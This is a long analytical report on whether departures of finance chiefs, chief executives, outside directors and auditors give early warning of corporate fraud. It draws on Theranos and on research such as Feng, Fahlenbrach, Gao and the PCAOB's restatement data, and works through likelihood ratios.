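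The SEC brought civil charges that March, and Holmes and the company settled. Holmes agreed to pay a penalty and give up majority voting control, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). In January 2022, a criminal jury convicted her of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud against investors. It acquitted her on the counts concerning patients, so her conviction did not depend on the wrong test results that had troubled the laboratory staff most. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including the patient counts. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

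The appeals court upheld all of this in February 2025 and refused a rehearing that December. The Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal, filed in May 2026 (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence, and the request was pending in January 2026 (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). By September 2026, the prison authorities planned to move her to a halfway house in Austin in August 2027 (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027*, 2026).

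### What turnover alone could have told an outsider

In 2014, a list of everyone who had left Theranos, with dates and job titles but no reasons, would have looked bad to an investor, though not much worse than the list at many other start-ups. Young companies run short of money, change direction and outgrow their first managers, and their staff leave for rivals. If 60 per cent of fraudulent start-ups lose a finance chief within three years, and 40 per cent of honest ones do (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. An investor who began with a 2 per cent estimate of the chance of fraud would raise it to about 3 per cent on learning that the finance chief had left, which would give little reason not to invest.

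A conversation with one former laboratory worker would have been much stronger evidence. Holmes had told *Fortune* that Theranos bought no analysers, but Cheung had spent six months watching colleagues use them. A former employee with a grudge might invent such a story, but this would rarely happen at a company that made Holmes's claim honestly. If the story were a hundred times as likely to come from a lying company as from an honest one, the same 2 per cent would become about 67 per cent. A second former employee's account would raise the figure again, though by less if the two had worked together and compared notes, as Cheung and Shultz had.

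General discontent is weak evidence of misconduct, because long hours, a harsh boss and missed deadlines drive people out of honest and dishonest companies alike. The people who left Theranos had plenty of ordinary complaints too. The useful question is whether someone who left saw evidence that contradicts a specific claim the company has made. Mosley, Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff had seen such evidence. Tevanian could only have told an investor that he had seen nothing to support the forecasts, though that would have been a reason to ask Holmes for the contracts.

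Investors also had evidence that did not come from former staff. Theranos kept promising Walgreens that it would draw blood from a vein in fewer than 10 per cent of patients, but it never got below 40 per cent. Walgreens tracked the figure and in August 2014 cut its target for 2015 from 500 stores to 200. PFM's managing partner went to a Walgreens for a test and had blood taken from a vein. He accepted Holmes and Balwani's assurance that Theranos's device had still done the analysis.

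The most prominent insiders did not leave in time to give a warning. General James Mattis joined the board in 2013, after retiring from the military command that covered the Middle East, and stayed until late 2016, more than a year after Carreyrou's article. An outsider who watched only the famous board members would have been reassured that they stayed.

One exit, that of laboratory director Rosendorff, left an official record, because federal rules require a clinical laboratory to tell regulators when its director changes, whether or not the company is public. Rosendorff had trained in laboratory medicine and overseen testing at a children's hospital for five years. His replacement, Sunil Dhawan, was Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours for Theranos in the following year. Rosendorff could have left for many reasons, but a company that took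 blood testing seriously would have had trouble explaining Dhawan's appointment.

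## Finance chiefs and chief executives who leave before a fraud is known

Research on executive turnover and accounting fraud covers exits before the manipulation starts, while it is hidden, and after it comes out. Theranos dismissed its finance chief more than three years before the date prosecutors gave for the start of the fraud. Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned while the accounts were false and few outsiders suspected it. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, left a week after newspapers began writing about his partnerships, too late for his exit to serve as a warning. Many of the figures that people quote come from the period after a fraud is exposed, when boards are removing the people they blame, so they provide little evidence on whether an exit gives early warning.

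### Turnover around a restatement

Leone, Hennes and Miller (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, sorted restatements into honest errors and irregularities, meaning deliberate misstatements. In the 13 months around an irregularity, 49 per cent of chief executives and 64 per cent of finance chiefs left. Most irregularities led to fraud-related class action lawsuits, while only one error did. Share prices fell by 14 per cent at the news of an irregularity and by 2 per cent for an error.

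The 64 per cent figure cannot be used to predict a restatement, because the 13 months it covers include the time after the announcement, when a board has every reason to dismiss the person who signed the accounts. An outsider who learned of such an exit would usually have learned of the restatement first. Pupecki (2024), in *Restatements and their ripple effects insights*, reports that 19 per cent of companies without a restatement changed finance chief in 2023. Dividing 64 by 19 gives a likelihood ratio above 3, although the two figures come from different periods, and this ratio reflects how boards respond to a scandal.

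Figures for a single calendar year have the same fault in a milder form. Among companies that restated their accounts in 2023, Pupecki found that 30 per cent changed finance chief that year and 22 per cent changed chief executive, against 19 and 15 per cent elsewhere, or about 1.6 and 1.5 times the rate. Some of those finance chiefs may have left before the restatement, but others left because of it. A new finance chief may also find the mistake while reviewing the predecessor's books, in which case the exit precedes the restatement even if the person who left suspected nothing.

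Executive turnover around a restatement can help distinguish bad restatements from harmless ones. *CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud* examined companies that restated their earnings between 1996 and 1999. Those whose chief executive left around the restatement were more likely to receive an SEC enforcement release in the following years. Chief executives also left more often when the restatement was more severe, so the size of the correction might have been about as informative.

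Executives who expect the accounts to unravel also have a reason to leave early, because the aftermath can hurt their careers. University of Arkansas' *Chief Financial Officers of Earnings-Restatement Firms Experience Higher Turnover, Study Finds* describes research comparing what happened to finance chiefs following restatements before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American reporting rules. The researchers found little evidence that the law changed how often these finance chiefs lost their jobs, but the penalties they faced in the job market grew.

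### Finance chiefs who leave before the manipulation starts

The best-known evidence on early exits comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that turnover among finance chiefs was higher in the three years before a manipulation. They attributed this to finance chiefs refusing to take part. Their sample was large for this field, starting from 676 companies that the SEC alleged had manipulated their accounts, according to the Foster School of Business's *Who Cooks the Books?*.

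Most of the support for that explanation comes from finance chiefs who stayed. Going Concern's *Pressure from CEOs More Likely to Lead CFO Shenanigans Than Monetary Gain* summarises research on the SEC's case files. At the 188 companies where the SEC charged both the chief executive and the finance chief, it accused 32 per cent of the chief executives of orchestrating the scheme, compared with 18 per cent of the finance chiefs. Chief executives of companies that manipulated their accounts were also more likely to have founded the company and to chair its board.

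Finance chiefs who took part in the fraud often faced serious penalties. At the nearly 300 companies covered by this part of the analysis, 54 per cent of the finance chiefs lost the right to serve as an officer, director or accountant of a public company. About 48 per cent paid a fine, with a median of only $50,000, and about 4 per cent faced criminal charges. These penalties may explain why some would rather quit. Others might give in because they could lose their jobs immediately if they refused, and the SEC might never notice the fraud.

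This evidence makes pressure from above plausible, but it does not show that the previous finance chief had refused anything, because the SEC's releases mostly concern the people in post when the accounts were false. Evidence of refusal has to come from an account of a particular exit, as it did for Mosley at Theranos.

Powerful chief executives could produce the same pattern even if no finance chief refused to falsify accounts. A founder who chairs the board may go through finance chiefs quickly because few people can stand working for them, and may also be more inclined to falsify accounts. If turnover and fraud had this common cause, turnover could still help an outsider predict fraud, but it would add little to knowing that one person controlled the company.

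The start dates are also a problem, because this research takes them from the SEC's allegations. If managers had been manipulating the accounts for a year or two before the alleged period, some exits that seem to come before the fraud really happened during it. Feng and colleagues also assume that the finance chief knew about the manipulation. They accept that in unusual cases a chief executive could have invented sales with a divisional manager's help and without the finance chief's knowledge, but they expect such cases to add noise to the results rather than bias them.

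A more serious rival explanation is that losing a finance chief does damage whatever the reason. McVay and Rabier (2025), in *How Resilient Are Firms' Financial Reporting Processes to the Sudden Loss of a CFO?*, studied finance chiefs who died suddenly and therefore cannot have left to avoid a scandal. Restatements or late filings more than doubled after the deaths, according to WashU Olin's *A CFO’s abrupt death can harm firms’ financial reporting* (2025). By contrast, Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that the deaths of outside directors had no visible effect on later bad events. Foster School of Business' *Financial Fallout* attributes the harm to the loss of knowledge that only the finance chief held, especially at smaller companies, and suggests that detailed written procedures and a succession plan would reduce it. Richter (2026), in *Accounting staff turnover may lead to future financial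 reporting problems*, reports a similar concern about the finance chief's staff.

These deaths weaken any study that treats restatements after a finance chief's exit as proof that the leaver saw something wrong. They do less to explain the findings of Feng and colleagues. A company that loses the one person who understood its accounts will make mistakes and miss deadlines, but the SEC's cases allege deliberate falsification. Most finance chiefs who resign also have time to hand over their work, so their exits should cause less disruption than a death.

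Even if every extra exit were a refusal, an outsider could not learn much from a single one, because finance chiefs change so often. Turnover among large companies worldwide was 8.9 per cent in the first half of 2024 alone, up from 8.3 per cent in the same half of 2023, according to figures from the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds that Fortune (2024) reported. That is in line with Pupecki's 19 per cent for a full year. If 19 per cent of ordinary companies change finance chief each year, and one year's chance does not depend on the last, the share with at least one change in three years is:

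1 − 0.81³ ≈ 47 per cent

Even if every company that went on to falsify its accounts had changed finance chief in the previous three years, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 ÷ 47, or about 2.1, because 47 per cent of ordinary companies would also have had a change. That ratio would raise a 2 per cent estimate of the chance of fraud to about 4 per cent. Turnover may well have been lower in the years that Feng and colleagues studied. At 10 per cent a year, 27 per cent of ordinary companies would have had a change within three years, and the highest possible ratio would be 3.7. The true ratio must be below these maximums, since some fraudulent companies kept the same finance chief throughout.

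An outsider could learn more from repeated exits. On the same assumption that 19 per cent of ordinary companies change finance chief each year, only about 9 per cent would do so in two or more of the three years. Repeated changes of finance chief at a company whose founder is also chair, and has a large personal stake in the share price, would be a better reason to read the accounts closely than any one departure.

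### Chief executives who leave while the trouble is hidden

Once manipulation is under way, the chief executive is the person most likely to be behind it, and exits mean something different. A paper by Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata, summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012), examined earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better than they are. It found that chief executives who did more of it were much more likely to be forced out later, but found no significant link with voluntary departures. On this evidence, outsiders should pay attention to forced departures of chief executives and can largely ignore voluntary ones.

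Research on secret investigations points the other way. The SEC normally investigates in private, so a chief executive may know of an inquiry long before investors do, and investors may never learn of it. *Jumping Ship* (Holzman, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a working paper revised in August 2025, compared companies under investigation with companies that were not. It found that chief executives of the investigated companies left more often while the public was unaware of the inquiry.

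When the SEC's inquiry eventually became public, the extra departures came in the months before the news; otherwise, they came mostly within about six months of the inquiry's opening. Many were quiet departures, which did not look forced and drew little notice, and share prices showed no particular reaction to them. Skilling's resignation, by contrast, was headline news and helped to prompt an SEC inquiry instead of following one.

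Holzman and colleagues argue that these chief executives were protecting their careers. Earlier research had found that public revelations of misconduct can severely damage managers' job prospects. The chief executives who left before an investigation became public, or whose company's investigation was never made public, found new posts at the same rate as those who left companies that the SEC was not investigating, so any who left to avoid blame seem to have succeeded.

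The same facts are also consistent with less calculating behaviour. A board that receives a letter from the SEC may ask its chief executive to go and agree to call it a resignation, which would help to explain why Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata found their effect only in exits that outsiders could see were forced. An innocent chief executive may leave to avoid two years of lawyers and document requests. The SEC may also be more likely to open inquiries at companies already in difficulty, where chief executives would be leaving anyway. Equal rehiring would be unsurprising if most of these people had done nothing wrong.

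SEC investigations that never became public make it harder to use executive exits to predict misconduct. Most of them ended without a formal allegation, since a public case would have revealed the inquiry. A departure that correctly signals a hidden investigation therefore counts as a false positive for misconduct. The SEC may have lacked proof in some cases, but there may equally have been no misconduct to prove.

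A single exit of this kind would be weak evidence of a hidden investigation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the SEC is secretly investigating 5 per cent of companies, and that chief executives leave 15 per cent of those in a year, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so learning of an exit raises the chance of a hidden investigation from 5 to about 7 per cent. The lack of a share-price reaction is consistent with investors being unaware of the investigations, but also with their judging correctly that most such exits are not a sign of trouble.

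### Ordinary reasons for leaving

Companies rarely attribute a finance chief's exit to accounting problems. Cheng (2014), in *Chief Financial Officer Turnovers and Firm Performance*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted 1,182 exits between 2002 and 2012 by the reason made public at the time. Cheng set aside exits whose announcements gave only the names of the old and new finance chiefs, which fit no category.

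| Public reason for the exit | Share of exits | What Cheng found |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement, health, death or family | Almost 40% | No link with the company's performance |
| Promotion, at the same company or elsewhere | About 20% | Better results did not make promotion more likely |
| Other interests or opportunities ("voluntary") | About 30% | Profitability had declined before the exit; accounting quality fell after it |
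| Restructuring | 7% | More likely after poor results; little or no improvement followed |
| Restatement, insider trading or fraud | 2% | More likely after poor results; little or no improvement followed |

About 24 of the 1,182 exits openly involved wrongdoing or a restatement, so they came too late to predict it. About 350 finance chiefs were said in company announcements to be leaving for other interests or opportunities. After these exits, reported earnings became a less reliable guide to the business, although Cheng found no change in the company's real activities. Before the exits, however, the accounts had been growing less like those of companies known to have misstated their results.

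Cheng suggests that these companies were moving towards more aggressive accounting and that their finance chiefs no longer agreed with the companies' aims. This would be a milder version of the refusals that Feng and colleagues inferred, and it would extend their idea from companies that the SEC caught to ordinary ones. A more innocent explanation fits nearly as well. American accounting rules leave finance chiefs considerable discretion, and a new one may use it differently without breaking any rule. The sudden deaths show that accounting quality can also fall simply because the old finance chief has gone. Cheng's measures of accounting quality are statistical estimates, so a decline in them is much weaker evidence of misconduct than a restatement, let alone an SEC case.

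Sorting exits by the official reason also depends on companies giving the real one. Cheng counted anyone who left at 65 or older as a retirement, whatever the announcement said, and accepted companies' word for some who retired as early as 50. A finance chief of 55 who refused to sign the accounts and then "retired" would be classed as harmless. Such a case would be hard to spot among the many retirements. Fortune reported that 54 per cent of finance chiefs who left in the first half of 2024 were retiring or moving to board work only, up 15 percentage points in a year. The reasons they gave included burnout and having enough money to stop.

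Current filings are no more revealing. The finance chief of Rollins, a pest-control company, resigned in May 2026 to pursue another opportunity, and the filing reported no disagreement over operations, policies or practices. The resignation is on a list of finance chiefs' exits in 2026 kept by Hudson Labs, which sells software for searching corporate filings.

Exits with alarming explanations are rare and tend to come too late, while those that might give early warning are mixed in with hundreds of retirements and job changes. Ignoring every exit with an ordinary explanation would avoid most of the false alarms, but it would also miss the quiet departures that Holzman and colleagues found and the voluntary ones that Cheng found. Following up every exit would mean investigating about a fifth of companies each year.

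Waiting to see where a departing finance chief goes next seems a sensible compromise, since a move to a bigger company is an obvious reason to leave. It might help identify those who refused to falsify accounts and had to leave in a hurry with no new job arranged. It would not have identified the chief executives who left during secret investigations, because they found new jobs as often as anyone else.

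## Outside directors who resign early

An outside director can leave a company more easily than a finance chief can. The seat is part-time, and the director usually has another career or is retired, so they don't rely on the fee for a living. Outside directors also know less than executives because they depend on management for much of their information. They may therefore resign over smaller concerns than an executive would, but those concerns may be poorly informed.

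Fahlenbrach and colleagues' data on large American companies contain 7,154 departures by independent directors. In an average year, 7.5 per cent of independent directors left. Boards had six or seven each, so 37 per cent of companies lost at least one in a given year. If every departure were treated as a warning, more than a third of the companies would come under suspicion each year.

The researchers identified departures by comparing the directors listed in successive proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. They dropped any year in which more than five directors left one company, because departures on that scale usually follow a takeover or a fight for control. The rule is sensible, but it would also exclude a mass resignation in protest, which might be the most alarming kind of exit.

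### Which departures count as a surprise

Fahlenbrach and colleagues used a Cox proportional hazards model to separate routine exits from puzzling ones. The model estimates how much each characteristic of a director or company multiplies the chance of leaving at a given length of service. Being 70 or older roughly tripled that chance, and missing more than a quarter of the previous year's meetings doubled it. A recent appointment to another board raised it by 21 per cent, and the chief executive's departure in the past year by 26 per cent. Members of the audit committee were 12 per cent less likely to leave than other directors.

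The crudest definition of a surprise counts everyone who leaves before 70, which covers 56 per cent of departures. Two stricter definitions use the model and its 75 per cent threshold. One uses only facts about the director, and the other adds facts about the company, including its recent results. Each classifies about 30 per cent of departures as surprises, mostly the same ones. Including the company's results makes a director who leaves after a visibly bad year more likely to count as an expected leaver, so the remaining surprises are mainly exits that public information does not explain.

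The paper describes its 75 per cent threshold as applying to a director's chance of serving one more year. But by its own counts, about 80 per cent of directors aged 70 or over stayed on in any given year, as did about 95 per cent of younger ones, so nearly every departure would count as a surprise. The figures make more sense if the model's percentage is the chance of lasting from appointment to that point, which is what a Cox model's survival function normally measures. If so, the threshold is stricter than it sounds, and surprise departures are mostly those of directors who leave well short of the usual length of service. The cut-off is arbitrary, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues acknowledge, but they got similar results at 50 and 80 per cent.

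In China, researchers can identify early departures without modelling. CEIBS's *Jumping off the Sinking Ship* explains that an independent director there may serve a listed company for at most two three-year terms, so anyone who leaves before six years counts as leaving early.

### What followed the surprises

The table shows the main results for the twelve months after a surprise departure, alongside the average for the whole sample. The percentage increases for restatements and lawsuits are the same in the 2015 working paper and the 2017 version that Fahlenbrach and colleagues published in the *Review of Financial Studies*.

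| Event in the next twelve months | Average for all companies | Extra after a surprise departure | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement for irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points | 25.5% |
| Shareholder class action alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points | 23.8% |
| Extreme one-month fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points | 9.4% |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 to 3.3 points | 16.5 to 17.5% |

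When the researchers put all departures together, expected and unexpected, they found no significant link with any of these events.

The relative increases that people tend to quote from this research sound larger than the underlying changes. Out of 1,000 companies with a surprise departure, about 20 would restate their accounts for irregularities within a year, compared with an average of about 16. Even on the strictest definition, about one company in eight had a surprise departure each year.

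Only the top two rows of the table concern anything like misconduct. A restatement counts as an irregularity if earlier researchers classed it as intentional, a regulator was involved, or a commercial database classed it as fraud. A class action only alleges fraud, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues accept that some of the alleged frauds may not have happened. Their sample contained 183 restatements for irregularities and 492 class actions, and the link with surprise departures is narrowly statistically significant for both. The result for the combined measure is firmer because it counts many more events, but most of those are sharp falls in the share price, which also happen at honest companies.

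The researchers controlled for company size, past returns, cash flow, new borrowing and other public facts, so the extra risk is beyond what an outsider could already work out. But surprise departures add little to the forecast. The model's pseudo R-squared, a measure of fit, was 0.13 with surprise departures and also 0.13 with all departures, which predicted nothing.

By the second year after a surprise departure, operating profit as a share of assets had also fallen by about 0.7 percentage points more than at similar companies where no independent director had left. Over the year following a surprise departure, the companies' shares lagged those of companies with none by 0.26 to 0.40 percentage points a month, or 3 to 5 per cent over the year, after adjustment for the usual risk factors. Directors who left early seem to have been right about the business more often than about fraud, which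 they may not have suspected.

Investors noticed some of this at the time. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found 361 departures announced outside the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and with no other company news around the same time. Share prices typically fell 0.4 to 0.7 per cent around surprise departures but did not fall around expected ones. Only two of the roughly 160 directors in this group who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management. Bar-Hava and colleagues likewise found that investors react to vaguely explained resignations, but too little.

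Gregory Gocek, reviewing the study for the CFA Institute, objected that Fahlenbrach and colleagues put great confidence in a statistical model when they could have used later reporting or interviewed former directors. Gocek also noted that a director with very long service may effectively be an insider. Gocek saw particular reason for concern when several surprise departures occurred close together, which was rare but associated with worse performance afterwards.

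### What 124 deaths can settle

Fahlenbrach and colleagues used 124 deaths of independent directors to test whether losing a director causes the later trouble. They found the deaths by searching news archives and company filings.

They used the deaths in a two-stage calculation, first estimating how much a death raised the chance that a company's year would count as having a surprise departure. The increase was 19 percentage points, well short of 100, partly because the model predicts that elderly directors will leave soon whatever the reason. They then estimated how much more often bad events followed the surprise departures that deaths had produced. If vacancies cause the harm, these departures should be as harmful as any others.

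Fahlenbrach and colleagues estimated that a surprise departure caused by a death raised the chance of a bad event by 17.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 16.9. The same kind of model without the deaths gave 3.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0. Because the first estimate is about as large as its standard error, they could not distinguish it from zero, and they concluded that directors had probably seen the trouble coming.

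That conclusion is too strong for the data. The usual 95 per cent range around the estimate runs from about −16 to +50 points, so it includes no effect, the 3 points they were trying to explain, and effects many times larger. Multiplying 19 per cent by 17.3 shows that bad events were about 3.3 points more common at companies where a director had died than at the rest, which is much the same as the increase after surprise departures. The difference could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that vacancies are harmless.

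With only 124 companies, the test was unlikely to detect a small effect. If each company had an 18.8 per cent chance of a bad event, about 23 would have one even without losing a director. If losing a director raised that chance by 3 percentage points, the total would be about 27, but luck alone would commonly move it by four in either direction.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues anticipated this objection, pointing out that Nguyen and Nielsen had detected a fall in share prices with a similar number of deaths. But a share-price movement can be measured after every death, whereas a bad event follows only about one in five. They also tested each type of event separately and estimated that a death made restatements and lawsuits slightly less likely. However, 124 companies would be expected to have only about two restatements for irregularities and five lawsuits, so a single case could determine whether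 the estimated effect was positive or negative.

The test showed a positive effect on extreme falls in the share price, significant at the 10 per cent level, and they accepted that losing a director might be a cause of these falls. When they used only sudden deaths, to exclude illnesses for which a board could prepare, the estimate for all bad events was 3.6 points. It was again not significant and close to the 3.1 points they were trying to explain.

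The deaths therefore do not show which explanation is right. This matters little for forecasting, because surprise departures came before trouble whatever the explanation, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether a company is already hiding something.

### Directors who left during known frauds

A 2017 study by Gao, Kim, Tsang and Wu provides better evidence that directors react to existing misconduct, because it started with cases of fraud. According to Alpha Architect's *Go Before the Whistle Blows*, 19.49 per cent of outside directors at fraudulent companies left unexpectedly during the fraud, compared with 12.31 per cent at companies of similar size in the same industry over the same period. Gao and colleagues generally counted a departure as unexpected if the director was under 70, the crudest of the definitions that Fahlenbrach and colleagues used.

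Turnover was higher when the fraud involved invented transactions or seriously misleading disclosures, lasted longer, or ended in a larger settlement. One would expect this if directors had some idea of what was going on, since a fictitious sale is harder to explain away than an aggressive estimate. Women, directors with larger shareholdings and directors with seats on several other boards were more likely to leave. A director with several seats has more to lose from a scandal, but can also give up a seat more easily.

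Jezer-Morton also reports that directors were more likely to leave boards that met more often during the fraud, which suggests that they were reacting to information rather than to being kept in the dark. The evidence is weak, and the cause could run the other way, because a board will meet more often when the company is in difficulty for any reason. The same doubt applies to the whole comparison. Gao and colleagues allowed for differences in company characteristics, but fraudulent companies often have failing businesses to hide, and a director may want to leave a failing business without knowing about the fraud.

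The extra 7 points of turnover and the extra 0.4 points of restatements differ so much mostly because they measure different things. Gao and colleagues counted departures, which are common, at companies they already knew to be fraudulent. Fahlenbrach and colleagues counted restatements for irregularities, which are rare, at companies where somebody had left. The risk of such a restatement starts at 1.57 per cent, so even a large proportional increase adds few percentage points. Ratios are easier to compare. Directors of fraudulent companies left at 1.6 times the normal rate, and companies with surprise departures had about 1.25 times the average risk of such a restatement.

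The remaining gap narrows once the unit is the company instead of the director. An outsider sees that somebody has left a board, and a board has several people who might leave. Suppose that each board has seven outside directors who decide independently. The chance that at least one goes during the period is:

honest company: 1 − (1 − 0.1231)⁷ ≈ 60 per cent

fraudulent company: 1 − (1 − 0.1949)⁷ ≈ 78 per cent

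The likelihood ratio for seeing at least one unexpected exit is then 78 ÷ 60, or 1.3, which is close to 1.25. The calculation is crude, because directors influence each other and the two studies cover different periods, but the results look compatible. Both imply that an early resignation is real but weak evidence of misconduct.

The two designs are also biased in different directions. Fahlenbrach and colleagues stopped counting twelve months after a director resigned, so they treated the resignation as a false alarm if a fraud was discovered two years later. That would make the signal look weaker than it is. Gao and colleagues included exits from any point in the fraud, however long before its discovery, but they could study only frauds that eventually came to light, which overstates the signal if resignations help to expose fraud.

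Liu, Huang and Huang (2025), in *More than solely reactive*, compared audit committee directors at companies that restated their accounts between 2004 and 2020 with those at companies that did not. Directors at the restating companies were significantly more likely to leave in each of four periods: before the misstatement, while it was happening, during the investigation, and after the announcement.

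This supports Gao and colleagues on exits during the misstatement. It fits less well with Zhang, who found that outside directors left at a higher rate only before violations began. Exits before a misstatement are hard to explain as a reaction to what directors have found, because there was nothing yet to find. Liu and colleagues interpret the early exits as a sign that directors anticipate trouble, but bad management may cause both the exits and the misstatements. The comparison also does not retest the forward-looking result, because its sample begins with companies known to have restated.

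### What a director gains by going early

Executive directors have good reason to stay and repair a troubled company, because leaving the board usually means giving up their job too, while outside directors have careers elsewhere and mostly risk their reputations. Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010) quotes this argument from an early version of Fahlenbrach and colleagues' paper, which covered 10,513 companies between 1989 and 2004. If the argument is right, the directors whom companies recruit for their independence and good name are the most likely to have left by the time a crisis comes.

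Directors have little reason to fear losing their own money. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), shareholders often name directors in lawsuits after a restatement, but there was no evidence that outside directors had paid any of the resulting settlements, because the company or its insurer pays them. The harm to directors comes later, when the firms that advise shareholders on voting recommend voting against them.

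Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied 409 companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001. Lawsuits and the SEC imposed few penalties on directors, but many lost their seats. In the three years after a company restated its earnings downwards, 48 per cent of directors left, compared with 33 per cent at companies with similar performance. Those exits came after the restatements, so they could not warn of them, but a director who expects a restatement has a reason to leave before it happens.

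Resigning early may not protect directors, however. Dou (2017), in *Leaving before bad times*, found that directors who resigned shortly before a lawsuit or restatement went on to lose more board seats than directors who stayed throughout, though fewer than those who left afterwards. Dou found no sign that the early leavers had given up the seats by choice or that companies had forced them out, and concludes that the market for directors was punishing them.

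This is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that leaving early helps a director's reputation. Perhaps directors misjudge how others will see their leaving, or care more about avoiding the extra work of a crisis than about future appointments. The directors who left may also have been the ones with the most to answer for. They might have fared even worse by staying, and Dou's comparison cannot show what would have happened if they had. If early exits are penalized, fewer directors will leave on a whim, so a departure should give outsiders more information.

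Concern for their reputations can also make directors more careful before trouble starts. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research by Masulis and Mobbs, who found fewer bad events at companies whose independent directors had strong reputational reasons to do the job well. These directors may prevent trouble, or they may choose safer companies.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggest paying directors in a way that makes it expensive to quit ahead of bad news, for example with shares that they forfeit on leaving. This might help companies keep experienced directors through a crisis. But it would also penalise a director who resigned because the rest of the board refused to stop a fraud, and it would give directors with many unvested shares another reason to keep the share price up. Outsiders would also see fewer early resignations.

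## Auditors who resign or are replaced

Outside directors depend on managers for most of what they know about a company, but an auditor can check what managers say. US public companies must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their annual accounts. The firm's staff read contracts, compare samples of sales with invoices and shipping records, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and examine the controls meant to catch errors. Hardly anyone else outside the company sees its books in such detail, so outsiders ought to be able to learn more from an auditor's exit than from a director's.

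Auditors test only a sample of a company's records, and they need managers' word on matters that documents cannot settle, such as whether a salesman has privately promised a customer a refund. An auditor who stops believing the managers cannot finish the audit, even if every figure tested so far was right.

### Why auditors resign

An auditor who approves false accounts may be held liable. Following earlier research, *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork* (Kim, Mande and Son, 2023) distinguishes audit risk, business risk and litigation risk. Audit risk is the chance of approving accounts that are seriously wrong. Business risk is the chance that a client in poor financial health will fail and damage the auditor's reputation and income. Litigation risk is the chance that investors who lose money will sue the auditor, often because the client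 has no money left. An auditor can usually respond by testing more, charging more or adding a warning to its opinion, and resigns when these are not enough.

Of the risks that can lead an auditor to resign, audit risk is the most closely connected with misconduct. But an honest company heading for bankruptcy is also a risky client, because its shareholders may sue the auditor that approved its last accounts. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) reviews several earlier studies that found resignations were more common when the risk of lawsuits or bankruptcy was high. An auditor may therefore resign because it expects the client to collapse, even if it doesn't suspect misconduct.

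### Resignations and dismissals

Most auditor changes are officially dismissals. In the 2018 paper, which covers American companies from 2000 to 2016, only 724 of 3,186 auditor changes (23 per cent) were resignations. Companies dismiss auditors for many ordinary reasons, such as a lower fee, a firm that knows the industry better, or a policy of changing every few years. In July 2016, for example, the utility American Electric Power invited several firms to bid for its audit and chose PricewaterhouseCoopers to replace Deloitte, which stayed on to finish that year's work. Wells and Loudder found in 1997 that share prices fell when auditors resigned, but not after auditor changes in general.

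The label of resignation or dismissal is not always reliable, because it comes from the company. A company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss it first to avoid embarrassment, so some reported dismissals are in effect worrying resignations. A resignation is much less worrying when the auditor gives the client plenty of time to find a successor.

The researchers behind the 2018 paper therefore looked for a second clue in the filings. A company must report promptly that its auditor has gone, even if it has not found another. One that planned the change can report the old auditor's exit and the new one's appointment together in a single Form 8-K. A company caught unprepared has to file twice. This happened in 944 of the 3,186 changes, with a median gap of 14 days and a gap of more than 43 days in a quarter of cases. A doctoral thesis by Lynch (2008) had already shown that investors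 care about the difference:

| What the company reported | Average abnormal share-price change |
|---|---|
| Old auditor out and new auditor in, in one filing | No significant change |
| Dismissal, with the new auditor in a later filing | −1.06% |
| Auditor declined to stand for re-appointment, new auditor in a later filing | −2.04% |
| Resignation, new auditor in a later filing | −2.86% |

When the researchers combined the two clues, only resignations with two filings were associated with a high likelihood that the previous year's accounts had been manipulated. These resignations were also associated with a higher risk of bankruptcy. One of their examples is Abakan, a small company whose auditor, Skoda Minotti, resigned in June 2015. Abakan took a month to find a replacement and reported no disagreement. Skoda had already questioned in earlier audit reports whether Abakan could stay in business.

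This is weak evidence about fraud because the researchers used the Beneish M-score instead of counting proven cases. The formula flags companies whose published figures resemble those of known manipulators. At the threshold they chose, it flagged more than half of the sample, which is implausibly high as a rate of false accounting among American listed companies. The bankruptcy result also suggests a more innocent explanation, that auditors leave failing companies abruptly and that such companies have unusual accounts even without fraud.

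### What tends to follow a change of auditor

Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, counted "Big R" restatements in *Data Points* (2025). In these restatements, a company announces that investors can no longer rely on accounts it has already published. About 3 per cent of companies announced one each year between 2005 and 2024. On average, 29 per cent of those companies had changed auditor in the year before the announcement, compared with 11 per cent of all companies in a given year.

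Dividing 29 by 11 gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6, or about 2.8 after removing the restating companies from the comparison group. That is roughly twice the ratio for the early resignation of an outside director, and it would raise the chance of a Big R restatement from 3 to about 8 per cent. The two ratios measure different things, because Fahlenbrach and colleagues counted restatements for irregularities, whereas a Big R restatement may correct an honest mistake. The PCAOB staff also pooled resignations with dismissals and did not adjust for company type. Small, struggling companies probably change auditors more often and make more accounting errors, so some of the association may reflect the kind of company rather than the change of auditor.

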